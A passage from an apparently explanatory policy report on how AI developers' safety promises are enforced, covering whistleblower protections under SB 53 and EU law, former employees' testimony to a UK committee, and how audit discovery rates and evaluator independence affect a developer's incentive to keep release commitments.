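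California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. A developer can't punish staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

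SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers has gaps that matter for release commitments. An engineer who works on products rather than safety may not qualify, and the protection doesn't cover going straight to a newspaper. Breaking a voluntary promise isn't a violation of the law, so the employee would have to show that it created a serious danger. Someone who knows only that a company skipped a promised test might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

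Former employees can talk more freely, and some have. On 13 October 2026, people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns gave evidence to Byrne's committee, and members immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). One person's account of a company may be mistaken or out of date, but auditors and legislators can use it to decide which records to ask for.

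### After someone finds a breach

Discovering a breach makes punishment more likely, though it isn't a punishment in itself. The reputation condition gives a rough idea of how much discovery matters. If outsiders have only a 50 per cent chance of discovering a breach, the largest temptation that the patient developer with a strict audience will resist falls from 90 to 45. If good audits raise the chance to 90 per cent, this limit rises to 81, and the developer will resist a temptation of 60 that it would have given in to before.

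When the audience is forgiving, the same audits raise the limit only from 13.5 to about 24, and the developer still breaks its promise. Verification therefore works best when someone is ready to act on the result. A customer's contract could reduce payments if an auditor reports a breach. An attorney general could use the auditor's findings as evidence that the developer misled the public.

The developer can also react by dismissing the evaluator. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners over their findings. Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, so the company could end it, though doing so just after a critical report would look very bad. Under the federal law that Amodei wants, a developer that broke a promise could no longer decide who was allowed to inspect it.
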